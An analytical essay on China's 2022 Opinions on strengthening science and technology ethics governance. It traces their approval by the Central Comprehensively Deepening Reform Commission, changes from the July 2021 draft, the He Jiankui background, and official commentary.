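# China's 2022 Opinions on science and technology ethics and their approval by the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission

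## The bodies involved and the path to the July 2021 draft

On 17 December 2021 the Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission (the Commission), a Chinese Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, approved a policy document on science and technology ethics. The administrative offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, published it on 20 March 2022 as the Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology (the Opinions). The Opinions require organisations whose work in the life sciences, medicine or artificial intelligence (AI) involves research in sensitive areas to set up an ethics review committee, an internal body that assesses research for ethical risk. Xiang Libin, a vice-minister of science and technology, called the document the country's first comprehensive guideline on the subject (Li, *Embedding Ethics into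 Sci-Tech R&D*, 2022).

### The Commission, the General Offices and the Ministry

The Commission began as a leading group, the Party's usual way of handling matters that involve several ministries. Senior officials in such a group meet and set policy, which the ministries then carry out. The Central Committee decided in November 2013 to create this one to steer a broad programme of economic and administrative reform, and Xi became its chair. In March 2018 a reorganisation of Party and state bodies made it a permanent commission with a firmer place in the hierarchy. Its deputies in 2021 were Li Keqiang, the premier, Wang Huning, the Party's chief ideologist, and Han Zheng, the executive vice-premier. All three attended the closed December meeting, according to the official summary, or readout, from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议* (2021).

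The Commission formally ranks below the Politburo and its Standing Committee, so Jia (2019) slightly overstated its position in *China approves ethics advisory group after CRISPR-babies scandal* by calling it the country's most powerful policymaking body. But four of the Standing Committee's seven members ran the Commission in 2021, so anything it approved was unlikely to meet resistance higher up. Its remit is also very broad. At one later meeting, its members discussed both digital government and local public finance, according to DigiChina's annotated translation of the readout, *Xi Pushes 'Digital Government,' Incentives for Researchers Before Party Reform Body* (2022).

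Readouts use the fixed phrase *shenyi tongguo*, "reviewed and approved", to mean that the Commission's members have considered a text that somebody else prepared and agreed that it may go forward. The Commission does not normally publish the text or issue it under its own name. Another body issues it later, sometimes after more editing, and only then do ministries and provinces have an instruction to follow. Outsiders cannot see how much the members changed before they agreed, because Xinhua releases only a list of titles and a few sentences on each subject.

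The General Office of the Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council issued the Opinions, as Xinhua reported in *China releases guidelines to strengthen governance over ethics in science, technology* (2022). These offices run the leadership's paperwork, meetings and communications. A document they issue jointly goes to both Party committees and government departments, but ranks a step below one that the Central Committee and the State Council issue in their own names. Press accounts tend to omit this distinction. For instance, MLex's *AI, life science in China to embrace regulations, guidelines on technology ethics* (2022) attributes the Opinions to the Central Committee and the State Council themselves.

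The Ministry of Science and Technology (the Ministry) is one of many State Council departments and not an especially strong one. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, described Chinese ministries as constantly competing to have the central leadership adopt their initiatives. He compared three approaches to AI at the time and judged the Ministry's the lightest, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves; the internet regulator, with its binding rules on algorithms, was in a stronger position. Approval by the Commission matters a good deal to a ministry in that position because it turns a departmental project into the leadership's policy.

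The Opinions are an instruction from the top of the Party and the state to the officials below, not a law. Laws come from the legislature, the National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee, and courts can apply them. Ministries have to write rules to carry out the Opinions, and a Party member who ignores them risks Party discipline, but no court can convict a researcher under them. The statute on the same subject is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Progress of Science* (2021), whose revised text appeared on the legislature's website one week after the Commission's meeting. 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023), in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that the revised statute called for better ethics rules and that the Opinions supplied national policy guidance and planning.

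### The He Jiankui affair

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. Nobody knew whether the procedure was safe, the girls could pass any change on to their children, and doctors had simpler ways of protecting a child from a father's HIV. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

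Accounts differ on how the project got past ethics review. In their 2022 Hastings Center essay, *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno say the committee approval was falsified, which agrees with what investigators in Guangdong province announced in January 2019. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, the record of a round table of Chinese scientists and ethicists that he co-chaired, assumed instead that the hospital's committee had approved the work while knowing too little about genome editing to judge it. The remedy depends on which account is right. Reviewers who lack the knowledge need training or a more expert committee above them, while forged approvals can be caught if someone outside the hospital checks them.

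Participants in the round table saw both kinds of weakness across the system. Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist, stressed that China already had rules, including a 2003 rule on assisted reproduction and a 2004 rule on human stem cells. She thought the problem was that the state had left review and approval to each institution's own committee, and these committees varied widely in competence. Jurisdiction was also split among the ministries for science, education and health, which left loopholes. Qiu Renzong, another bioethicist, wanted better supervision of military hospitals too. The biologist Sun Qiang said the ethics reviews funders required for animal experiments were easy to pass.

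Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of science, pointed out that some Chinese scientists and policymakers still saw looser ethical requirements as a competitive advantage, an attitude that a new committee alone would not change.

The criminal law also had a gap. The court convicted He of practising medicine illegally. Zhu and Moreno point out that if he and his team had been licensed medical providers, prosecutors pursuing malpractice would have had to show that a patient had died or suffered grave harm, and harm from an edited genome may not appear for many years. The National People's Congress narrowed the gap in December 2020, when it made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. Zhu and Moreno still found the regime too soft, because most of the detailed provisions on genetic research and assisted reproduction remained in administrative rules. They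 go too far when they call these rules not legally binding, since they themselves mention fines and the loss of licences as penalties, but their narrower complaint that these penalties were only administrative is more convincing.

### The National Ethics Committee

Scientists had asked for a national body before the Commission took the matter up. Zhai told Wang (2019), in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*, that people had long been calling for a top-level committee. In March 2019, four months after He's announcement, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019) proposed a bioethics body under the State Council. The proposal came from a task force that had been studying the frontiers of the life sciences.

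On 24 July 2019 the Commission approved a broader measure, a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the National Ethics Committee; some translators write "Commission"). This was the Commission's first step on research ethics. Xinhua's readout of the meeting, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第九次会议* (2019), lists the plan first among eleven documents, ahead of papers on traditional medicine, rural infrastructure maintenance and a Great Wall national park. The members dealt with all eleven in one afternoon, so the plan very probably reached them more or less complete.

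The bilingual version of the readout has one sentence on the subject, which calls for better rules, sounder governance mechanisms and stronger supervision of ethics. 潘 and 杨 (2023), in *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理*, quote another line from the same meeting, which defines the ethics of science and technology as a standard of value that scientific activity must observe. Neither sentence mentions gene editing, but the press linked the plan to the gene-editing scandal, and the timing makes it hard to doubt that the scandal gave the plan its urgency. The scandal does not explain why the committee's reach extended beyond medicine and biology. The Ministry already had work under way on AI. Zeng Yi, an AI scientist, told Jia's round table that an expert committee set up by the Ministry had published AI governance principles in June 2019, a month before the Commission met.

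A month after the meeting, the authorities had released few details. Symons reported in *China vows research oversight after gene-editing scandal* that Qiu hoped the committee would make biomedical rules less fragmented between ministries, find loopholes in enforcement and advise on punishments. Qiu compared it to Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body with no regulatory power. Duan expected the committee to do more, including helping to punish wrongdoers and providing higher-level review of experiments that a local hospital could not assess, though he conceded that its exact functions were still under discussion.

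The formal announcement followed the route that the Opinions would later take. The Commission gave its approval, and the Party and state then issued a joint notice. Caixin's *How China Is Sharpening Ethics Rules for Scientific Research* (2023) places that notice less than a year after the scandal, and adds that the National Ethics Committee has since set up three subcommittees, for the life sciences, medicine and AI. These are the three fields that the Opinions single out. Zhu and Moreno, like *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, date the committee's establishment to 2020. Probably some writers count from the notice and others from when the committee had members and began to work. At the time of Jia's round table, Duan described its composition as "nearly completed".

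### The draft of July 2021 and its authorship

On 28 July 2021, two years after the Commission had approved the plan for the committee, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology posted its *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the July 2021 draft) on its website for public comment. The English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributes the draft to the Ministry's Science and Technology Supervision and Trust-Building Department, which handles research integrity.

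The draft set no deadline for comments. It is unclear how long the Ministry accepted them, though the period must have ended by the time the Commission approved a version less than five months later. It is also unclear whether the Ministry ever published a summary of the comments. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a member of the public, another ministry or someone in the Party leadership asked for a particular change between the draft and the final text.

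Accounts differ on who wrote the document. Zhu and Moreno state that the National Ethics Committee "drafted and published" the Opinions in March 2022. The General Offices published them, so Zhu and Moreno may also be wrong about who drafted them. Sheehan, writing before the final text came out, treated the July 2021 draft as the Ministry's own. The draft supports him because it bears the name of a Ministry department and describes the National Ethics Committee from the outside, as one of the bodies to which it assigns duties.

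Still, the claim in the Hastings Center essay may be imprecise rather than false. According to the draft, the Ministry handles the daily work of the committee's secretariat. Ministry officials could therefore have prepared the text for the Ministry, the committee or both, and the committee's members may well have discussed it before it went online. The only established facts are that a department of the Ministry put its name to the draft in July 2021 and that the General Offices issued the final version the following March. The Ministry probably wrote the draft, but how much the committee contributed is unknown.

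The draft does not name the Commission. The Ministry presented the text as carrying out "decisions and arrangements" of the Central Committee and the State Council, but the phrase is standard in such documents and is weak evidence of any particular order. The opening lines are slightly better evidence of a link to the Commission. They define the ethics of science and technology as values and norms that scientific activity must abide by, which is close to the sentence that 潘 and 杨 quote from the Commission's July 2019 meeting. The Ministry may have taken the wording from the Commission, or it may have supplied the wording itself, if its officials helped prepare the plan that the Commission approved at that meeting.

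## The meeting of 17 December 2021 and how it was reported

The Commission held its twenty-third meeting since the 2018 reorganisation on the afternoon of Friday 17 December 2021. Nearly everything outsiders know about the meeting comes from the Chinese readout that Xinhua released the same day. Chinese newspapers print such readouts unchanged. The local paper in Nanhai, a district in the southern province of Guangdong, ran it the next day, starting on the front page and continuing on an inside page, where the longer of the readout's two passages on ethics appeared.

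### The agenda

Xi presided, and the Commission's three deputy heads attended. Xinhua also reported that the other members were present and that officials from the relevant Party and state departments observed. It named none of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the science minister or anyone from the National Ethics Committee attended.

The members approved five documents. The first listed was about a unified national market, meaning common rules across the country and an end to the barriers that local governments put up to protect their own firms. The next four covered government oversight, leading universities and academic disciplines, the ethics of science and technology, and private pensions to supplement the state scheme.

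Ethics takes up about 300 of the readout's roughly 2,250 characters, while the market and government oversight together take up about half. Xinhua's headline named the market, oversight and universities, the first three items on the list, and left out ethics and pensions. It followed the order of the list rather than the length of each item, since universities got only about 250 characters, fewer than ethics. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the leaders thought ethics unimportant. But ethics had moved down the list since July 2019, when the plan for the National Ethics Committee came first of eleven documents.

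### The two passages on ethics

Xinhua gave Xi's remarks on all five subjects in one paragraph. It then covered the subjects again at greater length, so ethics comes up twice. The later paragraphs open with "the meeting pointed out" or "the meeting stressed" and don't name a speaker.

Xi's part is a single sentence. In it he called science and technology ethics a standard of value that scientific activity must observe, and named five principles: improving human well-being, respecting the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risk, and openness and transparency. He also called for many parties to share in governance, and for a culture of "technology for good" with mechanisms to safeguard it.

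Very little of this was new. The five principles are headings in the July 2021 draft, in the same order, and the draft also has the lines on shared governance and on technology for good. Only the safeguard mechanisms were added. The definition dates from the July 2019 meeting, and 潘 and 杨 attribute it to "the meeting", not to Xi. Officials seem to have put Xi's sentence together from existing text, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks about research ethics or of any change he asked for.

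The longer passage begins by crediting the Party's central leadership with setting up the National Ethics Committee, improving the system of governance and making good progress since the Eighteenth Congress in 2012, at which Xi became leader. The Commission had approved the plan for that committee, so its members were partly praising their own work. The paragraph on the market opens with the same formula about the years since 2012. This formula is a convention of the genre, not an assessment of the committee's work. Xinhua did not mention the gene-editing scandal.

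Under the instructions that follow, officials are to promote innovation and prevent risk together, combine formal rules with self-restraint, and keep to "bottom-line thinking", a favourite phrase of Xi's for preparing for the worst case. Ethical requirements should apply throughout research and development and in every field of innovation. Officials should also watch for early signs of trouble, study problems in advance, regulate in good time and keep risks controllable. This last aim is modest, since it allows dangerous research as long as somebody can contain the danger. Much of this, too, was already in the July 2021 draft, some of it in nearly the same words.

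Neither passage names artificial intelligence, gene editing or medicine, and the most specific wording is "every field". The Ministry's July 2021 draft had named AI twice, once among the fields whose institutions must have an ethics review committee and once among the fields that needed their own norms. The members presumably saw a similar text in December. But anyone who cites the readout as a statement by Xi on AI ethics is attributing to the summary something that appears only in the document.

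### The warning against over-extending ethics

The last sentence of the longer passage has no counterpart in the July 2021 draft. It requires officials to avoid the *fanhua* (overgeneralization) of ethical issues (避免把科技伦理问题泛化) and to work for a "positive interaction" between high-quality development and high-level security in innovation.

*Fanhua* means to generalise something, or to stretch it beyond its proper range. Chinese diplomats use the word when they accuse the United States of overstretching the idea of national security to justify export controls. The complaint about ethics is similarly that people may call something an ethical problem when it is a technical or commercial one, or no problem at all. The warning appeared again in March 2022, in a clause about the news media in the General Offices' *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022).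 This meaning is hard to see in the English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has the media "avoid generalization on S&T ethics issues" and so sounds like advice against sloppy journalism.

The warning also seems to conflict with the instruction just before it, to carry ethics into every field. The two are compatible if the Commission meant that every laboratory should consider ethics but that most laboratory work falls outside the remit of an ethics review committee. Xinhua gave no example that would show whether the Commission meant this.

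It also did not make clear whom the warning was for. The Commission may have been worried that regulators and committees would burden ordinary research with too many reviews. The scientists and policymakers Duan Weiwen had described, who saw looser requirements as a competitive advantage, would have welcomed a warning against that. Or the Commission may have been worried about public argument, with journalists turning an unpopular technology into a moral scandal. The later clause on the media fits this second concern better. But the December warning came at the end of a series of instructions to officials, in a sentence that also mentioned development and security, so the drafters were probably at least as concerned about over-regulation.

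Some Chinese scholars have described this kind of problem. Wang Shuo writes in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* that the core concept has grown vaguer as everyone has started talking about ethics. Wang says the term has spread beyond the ethics of research and of particular technologies to the social ethics of a technological age. A term that broad could cover almost any complaint about a new product. The legal scholar 赵精武 (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, finds the scope, standards and procedures of AI ethics review unclear, and proposes requiring review committees only at institutions whose research involves sensitive fields. But he also finds that existing reviews are often a formality, and a warning against too much ethics does not fix that.

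The other half of the sentence pairs "high-quality development" with "high-level security". "High-quality development" is Xi's term for growth that depends more on innovation and efficiency than on the volume of investment. Home-grown innovation is central to the programme, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *safeguard technological security*, which also traces how Chinese science policy became more focused on security and more state-directed during the 2010s. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so "high-level security" can cover a laboratory accident as well as a threat to the state. By pairing the two goals, the Commission told officials to pursue both without sacrificing either. They should control research that could end in disaster and leave the rest free enough to produce results. The warning favours development, because each additional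 question that counts as ethical gives a committee another reason to hold up a project.

The pairing is standard, and "high-quality development" is also in the title of the oversight document that the members approved the same afternoon. The warning is more distinctive. It first appears in the public record on 17 December, and no outsider knows who wrote it. The Ministry may have added it while revising the draft, perhaps because another department asked for it, or a member of the Commission may have insisted on it. Only the version sent to the Commission could settle this, and it is not public.

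### The English-language reports

English-language reports gave much less detail. The earliest, Xinhua's *Xi stresses building unified national market, enhancing government oversight efficacy* (2021), which China Daily's website carried at 20:38 that evening, is three sentences long and does not mention ethics. *Xi Jinping stresses expediting development of unified national market* (2021), from the state broadcaster's international channel, CGTN, was last updated at 22:07. It ends with one sentence in which Xi calls the ethics of science and technology a code of values and wants science to serve the greater good. It gives none of the five principles and does not report that the Commission had approved an ethics document, though it also leaves out the other four documents.

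China Daily's own article the next morning gave more detail. Cao (2021), in *Xi highlights need to build unified market*, reported the approval and listed all five principles near the end. Cao also kept a distinction that Xinhua's English service dropped, using "guideline" for documents with "guiding opinions" in their Chinese titles and "proposal" for those with plain "opinions". However, "proposal" is a poor translation for an instruction that the leadership had just approved. Cao also translated the commission's name as the "Central Committee for Deepening Overall Reform", which is easy to confuse with the Party's Central Committee.

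A longer Xinhua report, *Xi stresses building unified national market, enhancing government oversight* (2021), includes the ethics guideline among the approved documents but mentions only well-being, the right to life, and openness and transparency. It introduces these with "such as" and omits fairness and the control of risk. China Daily's bilingual edition of 20 December sets this English beside a Chinese sentence that has all five principles. The editors also shortened the Chinese, removing the clause on shared governance from Xi's sentence and the entire longer passage on ethics.

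None of these English reports includes that longer passage. They mention some uncontroversial principles that Xi favoured, but leave out the Commission's aim of extending ethical requirements to every field of innovation and its warning against stretching ethics too far. The editors were probably cutting for length rather than hiding the warning from foreigners, since Xinhua and China Daily also left out the longer passages on universities and pensions and gave the space to the market and government oversight.

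### What a readout can show

Xinhua's text establishes the date, the chair, the deputies who attended and the titles of the documents, and it shows what the leadership was willing to tell the public and lower officials. It also helps to date changes. The warning existed by 17 December. The document's title that day was still "Guiding Opinions", as in July, but the General Offices issued it as "Opinions" in March, so at least the title changed after the Commission approved it.

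Outsiders cannot tell from the readout who spoke about ethics, for how long, or whether anyone objected. "The meeting pointed out" may introduce a point somebody made in the room or a line staff had written beforehand. Even Xi's name is a weak guide to who said what, because the definition of ethics attributed to "the meeting" in 2019 had been reattributed to him by 2021. For the next three months, people who wanted to know what was in the approved document had only these 300 characters and the July 2021 draft to go on.

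The legislature, by contrast, publishes the laws it adopts. On 24 December its Standing Committee revised the Science and Technology Progress Law, effective 1 January 2022. Article 103, in the English text from China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), gives a national ethics committee a statutory basis and requires research institutes, universities and companies to set up ethics review. CSET's translation has a further clause in Article 82 on ethics review in international collaboration. Article 107 prohibits research that violates scientific ethics, and Article 112 allows the authorities to recover public money, confiscate illegal gains and, in serious cases, bar offenders from publicly funded projects for a period.

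## The text published in March 2022 and how it differs from the draft

Xinhua published the full text of the Opinions online early in the evening of 20 March 2022 and reported that a notice had ordered every region and department to carry them out. The Chinese text has six parts. It opens by saying, as the July 2021 draft did not, that Chinese research is advancing fast and raising more ethical problems, while the institutions for dealing with them are imperfect, the rules are incomplete and some fields lag behind others.

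### How the Opinions work

Five governance requirements come first, mostly about how officials should regulate. "Ethics first" means preventing problems at the source and applying ethical standards throughout a project. "Compliance with laws and regulations" commits officials to building up a body of law in this area. "Agile governance" means watching for new risks and revising norms quickly. The last two requirements are to fit the system to China's stage of development and culture, and to cooperate abroad and help shape global rules. The General Offices want a system that suits national conditions and matches international practice, but they don't indicate which takes priority if the two conflict.

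The five principles, which Xi had listed in December, apply to the research itself. The first, improving human well-being, means that research should serve economic growth, social progress, people's livelihoods and the environment. The second, respect for the right to life, means avoiding physical and mental harm as far as possible, protecting dignity and privacy, and getting participants' free and informed consent. Researchers should also use fewer laboratory animals, replace them where they can and refine their procedures. The third, fairness, means respecting religious and cultural differences and preventing discrimination. Under the fourth, researchers should assess uncertainty honestly and prevent misuse of their results. The fifth encourages public participation and calls for a way to disclose work that raises major or sensitive ethical issues. The principles have no order of priority,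 so they don't settle whether economic growth or privacy comes first when the two conflict.

The National Ethics Committee guides and coordinates the system. Its member institutions write norms, supervise reviews and handle education within their remits. Local authorities and the departments in charge of particular industries oversee the organisations under them and report regularly to the National Ethics Committee. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies do most of the daily work. The Opinions still leave review to each institution's own committee, an arrangement Zhai Xiaomei had blamed for earlier failures, but they add more supervisors.

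CSET's English translation makes it hard to tell which organisations must have an ethics review committee. It applies the duty to organisations working in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI, "or whose research involves sensitive S&T ethics areas". The Chinese has no "or", so it covers organisations in those fields only if their research touches sensitive areas. The General Offices did not define "sensitive", but a company that uses AI only to schedule warehouse deliveries could reasonably think itself exempt. Ten central bodies later copied the sentence word for word into the 2023 Measures, the rules on review procedure. Jiang (2023) read it the same way in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, reporting that a committee is compulsory if the research subjects are "ethically sensitive".

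The Opinions require at least an ethical risk assessment for every scientific or technological activity. If the activity involves people or laboratory animals, the organisation's own ethics committee must approve it. An organisation that cannot meet the conditions for a committee must commission another organisation's committee. The Chinese text requires these committees to "guard the ethical gate" (把好科技伦理关). CSET's English translation renders this as "grasp the relationship between S&T and ethics", which loses the point that a committee can stop a project.

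The National Ethics Committee must draw up a list of high-risk activities, and anyone who carries one out must register it. Local authorities and industry departments must set up a system for experts to re-examine the review committee's decisions on these activities. Publicly funded programmes must include ethics checks at every stage, from the call for proposals to the final assessment.

An organisation first investigates suspected violations by its own staff. If the organisation or its head is under suspicion, the department above it investigates instead. Penalties start with an order to correct or stop the work and extend to recovery of grants, loss of honours and professional qualifications, and a temporary ban on state-funded research. Public servants and Party members also face discipline, and people suspected of crimes are dealt with under criminal law. The list does not include fines.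 In CSET's translation, organisations must "strictly hold violators accountable", which is a little harsher than the Chinese text, where this applies only to serious cases.

### An example: testing AI on volunteers

Suppose that in spring 2022 a private company was developing software to detect from a driver's face and voice whether he was too tired to drive. The company wanted to test it on paid volunteers in a simulator.

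The company worked in AI, so it needed its own committee if the research was sensitive. It would probably have assumed the research was sensitive, since it planned to record people's faces and keep them awake, but there was no official definition to check this against. Either way, the test involved human subjects, so a committee had to approve it. The company could set one up or, if it could not meet the conditions, ask a university's committee to do the review. 顾 and colleagues noted in April 2023 that many AI companies had already begun forming committees voluntarily.

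The committee could take its questions from the five principles. It needed to know whether the lack of sleep could harm the volunteers, whether they knew what would happen to the recordings and could refuse, and whether the software worked equally well on different groups of people. The Opinions give much less guidance on procedure. They do not set the committee's size or membership, a deadline, or the papers an applicant must submit. They call for approval "in accordance with regulations", but the national rules on ethics review dated from 2016 and covered only biomedical research, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s new bioethics guideline ‘most comprehensive’ since He Jiankui gene-edited baby scandal*. A simulator test of driving software probably fell outside those rules, so the company could borrow a hospital's procedure or invent its own.

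The company would then have been stuck at registration. High-risk work had to be registered, but the National Ethics Committee had not yet issued its list of such work, so the company could not have found out whether its test counted. It also would have had no registration procedure to follow and no settled way for experts to re-examine the committee's decision. Ministries did not fill these gaps until almost eighteen months later, in the Measures of 7 September 2023. 周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, count the list and the expert re-examination among the innovations of those rules. Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) cites unclear responsibilities and nonstandard procedures as official reasons for the rules, and this company would have faced both.

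Other duties could take effect at once. The project leader had to supervise the team and stay within what the committee had approved, and the company had to monitor risks throughout the test. If the company had a foreign partner, the project also had to pass review in the partner's country.

The enforcement measures were better suited to a university than to a company like this one. The department that oversees a university can investigate its president, but a private company may have no obvious equivalent above it. The company also had no grant to lose and might not have cared about a ban on state-funded research, so the main threat would have been an order to stop the test.

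### Changes since the July 2021 draft

The published text shares its structure and many sentences with the draft, and CSET's introduction to the draft describes the two versions as closely alike. The revisions strengthened some duties and reduced some of the penalties.

| Subject | July 2021 draft | March 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | No explicit call to strengthen it | Strengthen the Party's centralised, unified leadership of science |
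| Governance requirements | Four | Five, with legality added |
| National Ethics Committee | "Highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination | Guides and coordinates |
| Duty of AI organisations to form committees | Yes | Yes, in nearly the same words |
| Research on humans and animals | Committee approval for high-risk work | Committee approval for all such work |
| List of high-risk activities | Study the idea | National Ethics Committee to draw it up |
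| Registration | Explore a public register of committees and of projects with major risks | Compulsory for high-risk work; no mention of a public register |
| Certification of committees | Certifiers without Chinese government approval carry no weight | Explore certification; no bar on particular certifiers |
| Legislative research | "Key areas", no dates | Life sciences, medicine and AI, in 2021–2025 |
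| Joint projects with foreign partners | Strengthen review | Pass review in each partner's country; experts re-examine high-risk cases |
| Bans on offenders | Temporary or permanent, from state-funded work or from the relevant research altogether | Temporary, from state-funded work only |
| Ethics teaching in relevant degrees | Compulsory | "Important"; universities encouraged to offer courses |
| News media | Report accurately | Report accurately and avoid over-extending ethical issues |

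The wider approval rule probably matters most in practice. Under the draft, a researcher could argue that an experiment on volunteers did not need a committee's approval because the risk was low. The final text removes that argument, though ministries can still make exceptions later under the words "in accordance with regulations".

The draft proposed a public register so that society as well as government departments could supervise risky projects. In the March text, the General Offices made registration compulsory but dropped the public register. They kept the general promise to disclose sensitive work, but compulsory registration gave outsiders such as journalists and patient groups no definite benefit.

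The final text drops the draft's description of the National Ethics Committee as the "highest" body and its statement that the committee reviews and regulates. Duan Weiwen had hoped in 2019 that the committee would review experiments too difficult for a local hospital to judge, but the final text assigns second reviews to experts under local and industry authorities. Other ministries may well have objected to the draft's wording, though no public document confirms this. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the committee's secretariat, and a "highest" regulator run from there could have intruded on the health and agriculture ministries' responsibilities.

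Dropping permanent bans is surprising after the He Jiankui affair, because the authorities had barred He for life from applying for state research funds. The drafters were probably matching the revised Science and Technology Progress Law, whose bans from publicly funded projects are also temporary. It is less likely that the leadership disliked permanent bans in general, since the passage on government oversight in Xinhua's readout of the December meeting calls for lifetime bans and lifetime accountability.

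The published Opinions also add an instruction to officials to get clear provisions on ethics oversight and punishment into the country's basic legislation on innovation. By March 2022 the revised law already had such provisions. The drafters may have written the instruction before the law passed and left it in, or they may have wanted more detailed provisions later.

The draft's rule on certifiers, which the final text dropped, would have covered foreign accreditation schemes. Without it, a funder may count foreign accreditation in a committee's favour. Some smaller changes also loosened the text. The draft stated that participants must understand the risks and benefits and may withdraw, while the final version keeps only their right to know and to choose. The draft also required scientists to discuss ethics with the public, whereas under the final text officials encourage them to do so.

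### The phrases from the December meeting

Besides the warning against over-extending ethics, the December readout and the March text share several phrases that the July draft lacks, such as "risk awareness" and the line on development and security. These phrases may not all have come from the Commission. The Ministry had more than four months to revise the draft before the meeting, and whoever wrote the readout presumably had the revised version. A phrase in that version could have ended up in both the readout and the final text even if no member of the Commission had mentioned it.

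Registration, review in both countries and the wider approval rule do not appear in the readout, but the Commission may have discussed any of them.

In the March text, the line on development and security is in the opening statement of aims, far from the warning, which now applies only to the news media. The staff who wrote the readout may have joined two separate parts of the document, or the Commission may have approved a general warning that somebody later narrowed. The first explanation is simpler, but the new title shows that editors changed the text after the meeting. They may also have cut the phrase about applying ethics to every field of innovation, which is in the draft and the readout but not in the final text.

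Whatever the Commission intended, the published warning is too narrow for a company to cite when arguing that a review committee had gone too far.

### The change of title

The evidence is against CSET's claim, in a note to its translation, that by dropping "Guiding" from the document's title, the General Offices "downgraded it in authoritativeness".

The rank of a Chinese policy document depends mainly on who issues it, so this document gained authority when it moved from a department of the Ministry to the General Offices. The word "Guiding" in a title has little effect on rank. The joint Party and government regulations on official documents, in force since 2012, list "opinions" as one of fifteen types and do not list "guiding opinions" separately.

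Issuers at different levels use both "Opinions" and "Guiding Opinions" as titles. The Gazette of 10 April 2022, which lists the ethics document first, also contains "Opinions" from the State Council itself and from two ministries, and "Guiding Opinions" from the environment ministry alone (State Council, 2022). If the longer title signalled higher rank, the environment ministry's document would outrank the State Council's. The Central Committee and the State Council have also used the longer title at the highest level, issuing "Guiding Opinions" on product quality in their own names in 2017.

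The other documents from the December meeting show the same thing. In spring 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued the one on a unified national market in their own names, which made it the highest-ranking document published from the meeting, yet it had the supposedly weaker title of plain "Opinions". The education and finance ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued "Several Opinions" on leading universities. The State Council's General Office issued "Opinions" on private pensions dated 8 April, which the government published on 21 April, according to China Daily. All three kept the titles they had at the meeting. The fifth document, on government oversight, was the only other one with "Guiding" in its title, but the government does not appear to have published it, so it cannot be used to check whether editors routinely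 dropped the word.

The ethics document does not mention the Commission. The General Offices that issued it could speak for the Party leadership and the government without citing the Commission. Lower-ranking issuers had more reason to mention approval from above. The three departments that issued the universities document wrote in its opening paragraph that the Commission had approved it, and the State Council's General Office cited the consent of the Central Committee and the State Council for the pensions document.

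In October 2022 the Party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences issued measures to carry out the Opinions and assigned the work to named departments, so officials did not treat the new title as a sign that the document was weaker. No public source explains why the title changed, and the editors may simply have preferred a shorter one.

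## Official commentary, outside criticism and later rules, 2022 to 2026

### How officials and state media explained the Opinions

Xinhua's English release of 21 March 2022 listed the five principles, mentioned early warning of ethical risks and reported that governance should suit "the conditions of the country". It left out the duty to set up ethics review committees and the planned list of high-risk activities, so foreign readers learned little about what laboratories would have to do.

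China Daily quoted Ministry officials at greater length in *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022), which the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted. Vice-minister Xiangli Bin (Xiang Libin in some English reports) admitted that ethical governance could not keep up with the growth of Chinese science and called science and technology "a double-edged sword". Dai Guoqing, head of the Ministry's department for supervision and research integrity, described a review system with several layers. His deputy, Feng Chujian, wanted to stop unethical experiments before they started and warned against treating supervision as an afterthought or a formality.

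Two members of Jia's 2020 round table also commented. Zhai Xiaomei, by then a member of the National Ethics Committee, linked the Opinions' respect for life and dignity to the Civil Code that took effect in January 2021, and spoke about the rights of people in medical trials. At the round table she had criticised the reliance on each institution's own committee, but China Daily quotes nothing from her on this. Zeng Yi published a commentary in China Science Daily on 22 March, which his institute translated into English as *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology*. He wrote that AI research had no clear system of review at different levels, and he expected "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions" to contribute to the well-being of humankind.

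In *Science and morals*, the state magazine Beijing Review also used the image of the double-edged sword, and described the new code as a "preemptive strike" on experiments that might offend public morality. This is an odd description, since the code was published more than three years after He Jiankui's announcement. But the magazine at least named him and admitted that his case had exposed loopholes, which neither Xinhua's release nor China Daily's article did.

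Four ideas recur in this commentary: technology can help or harm, the state should act before anyone is harmed, rules must fit national conditions, and China's rules will benefit the world. The last two are in some tension, since a framework built around one country's stage of development is not obviously a model for others. Zeng dealt with this by treating cultural difference as normal and asking for inclusive cooperation. Officials later took the same approach in international documents. An action plan on AI ethics, released in Shanghai in July 2026 under the guidance of the industry ministry, calls on every country to act in light of its own national conditions, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

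### Where the commentary did not match the text

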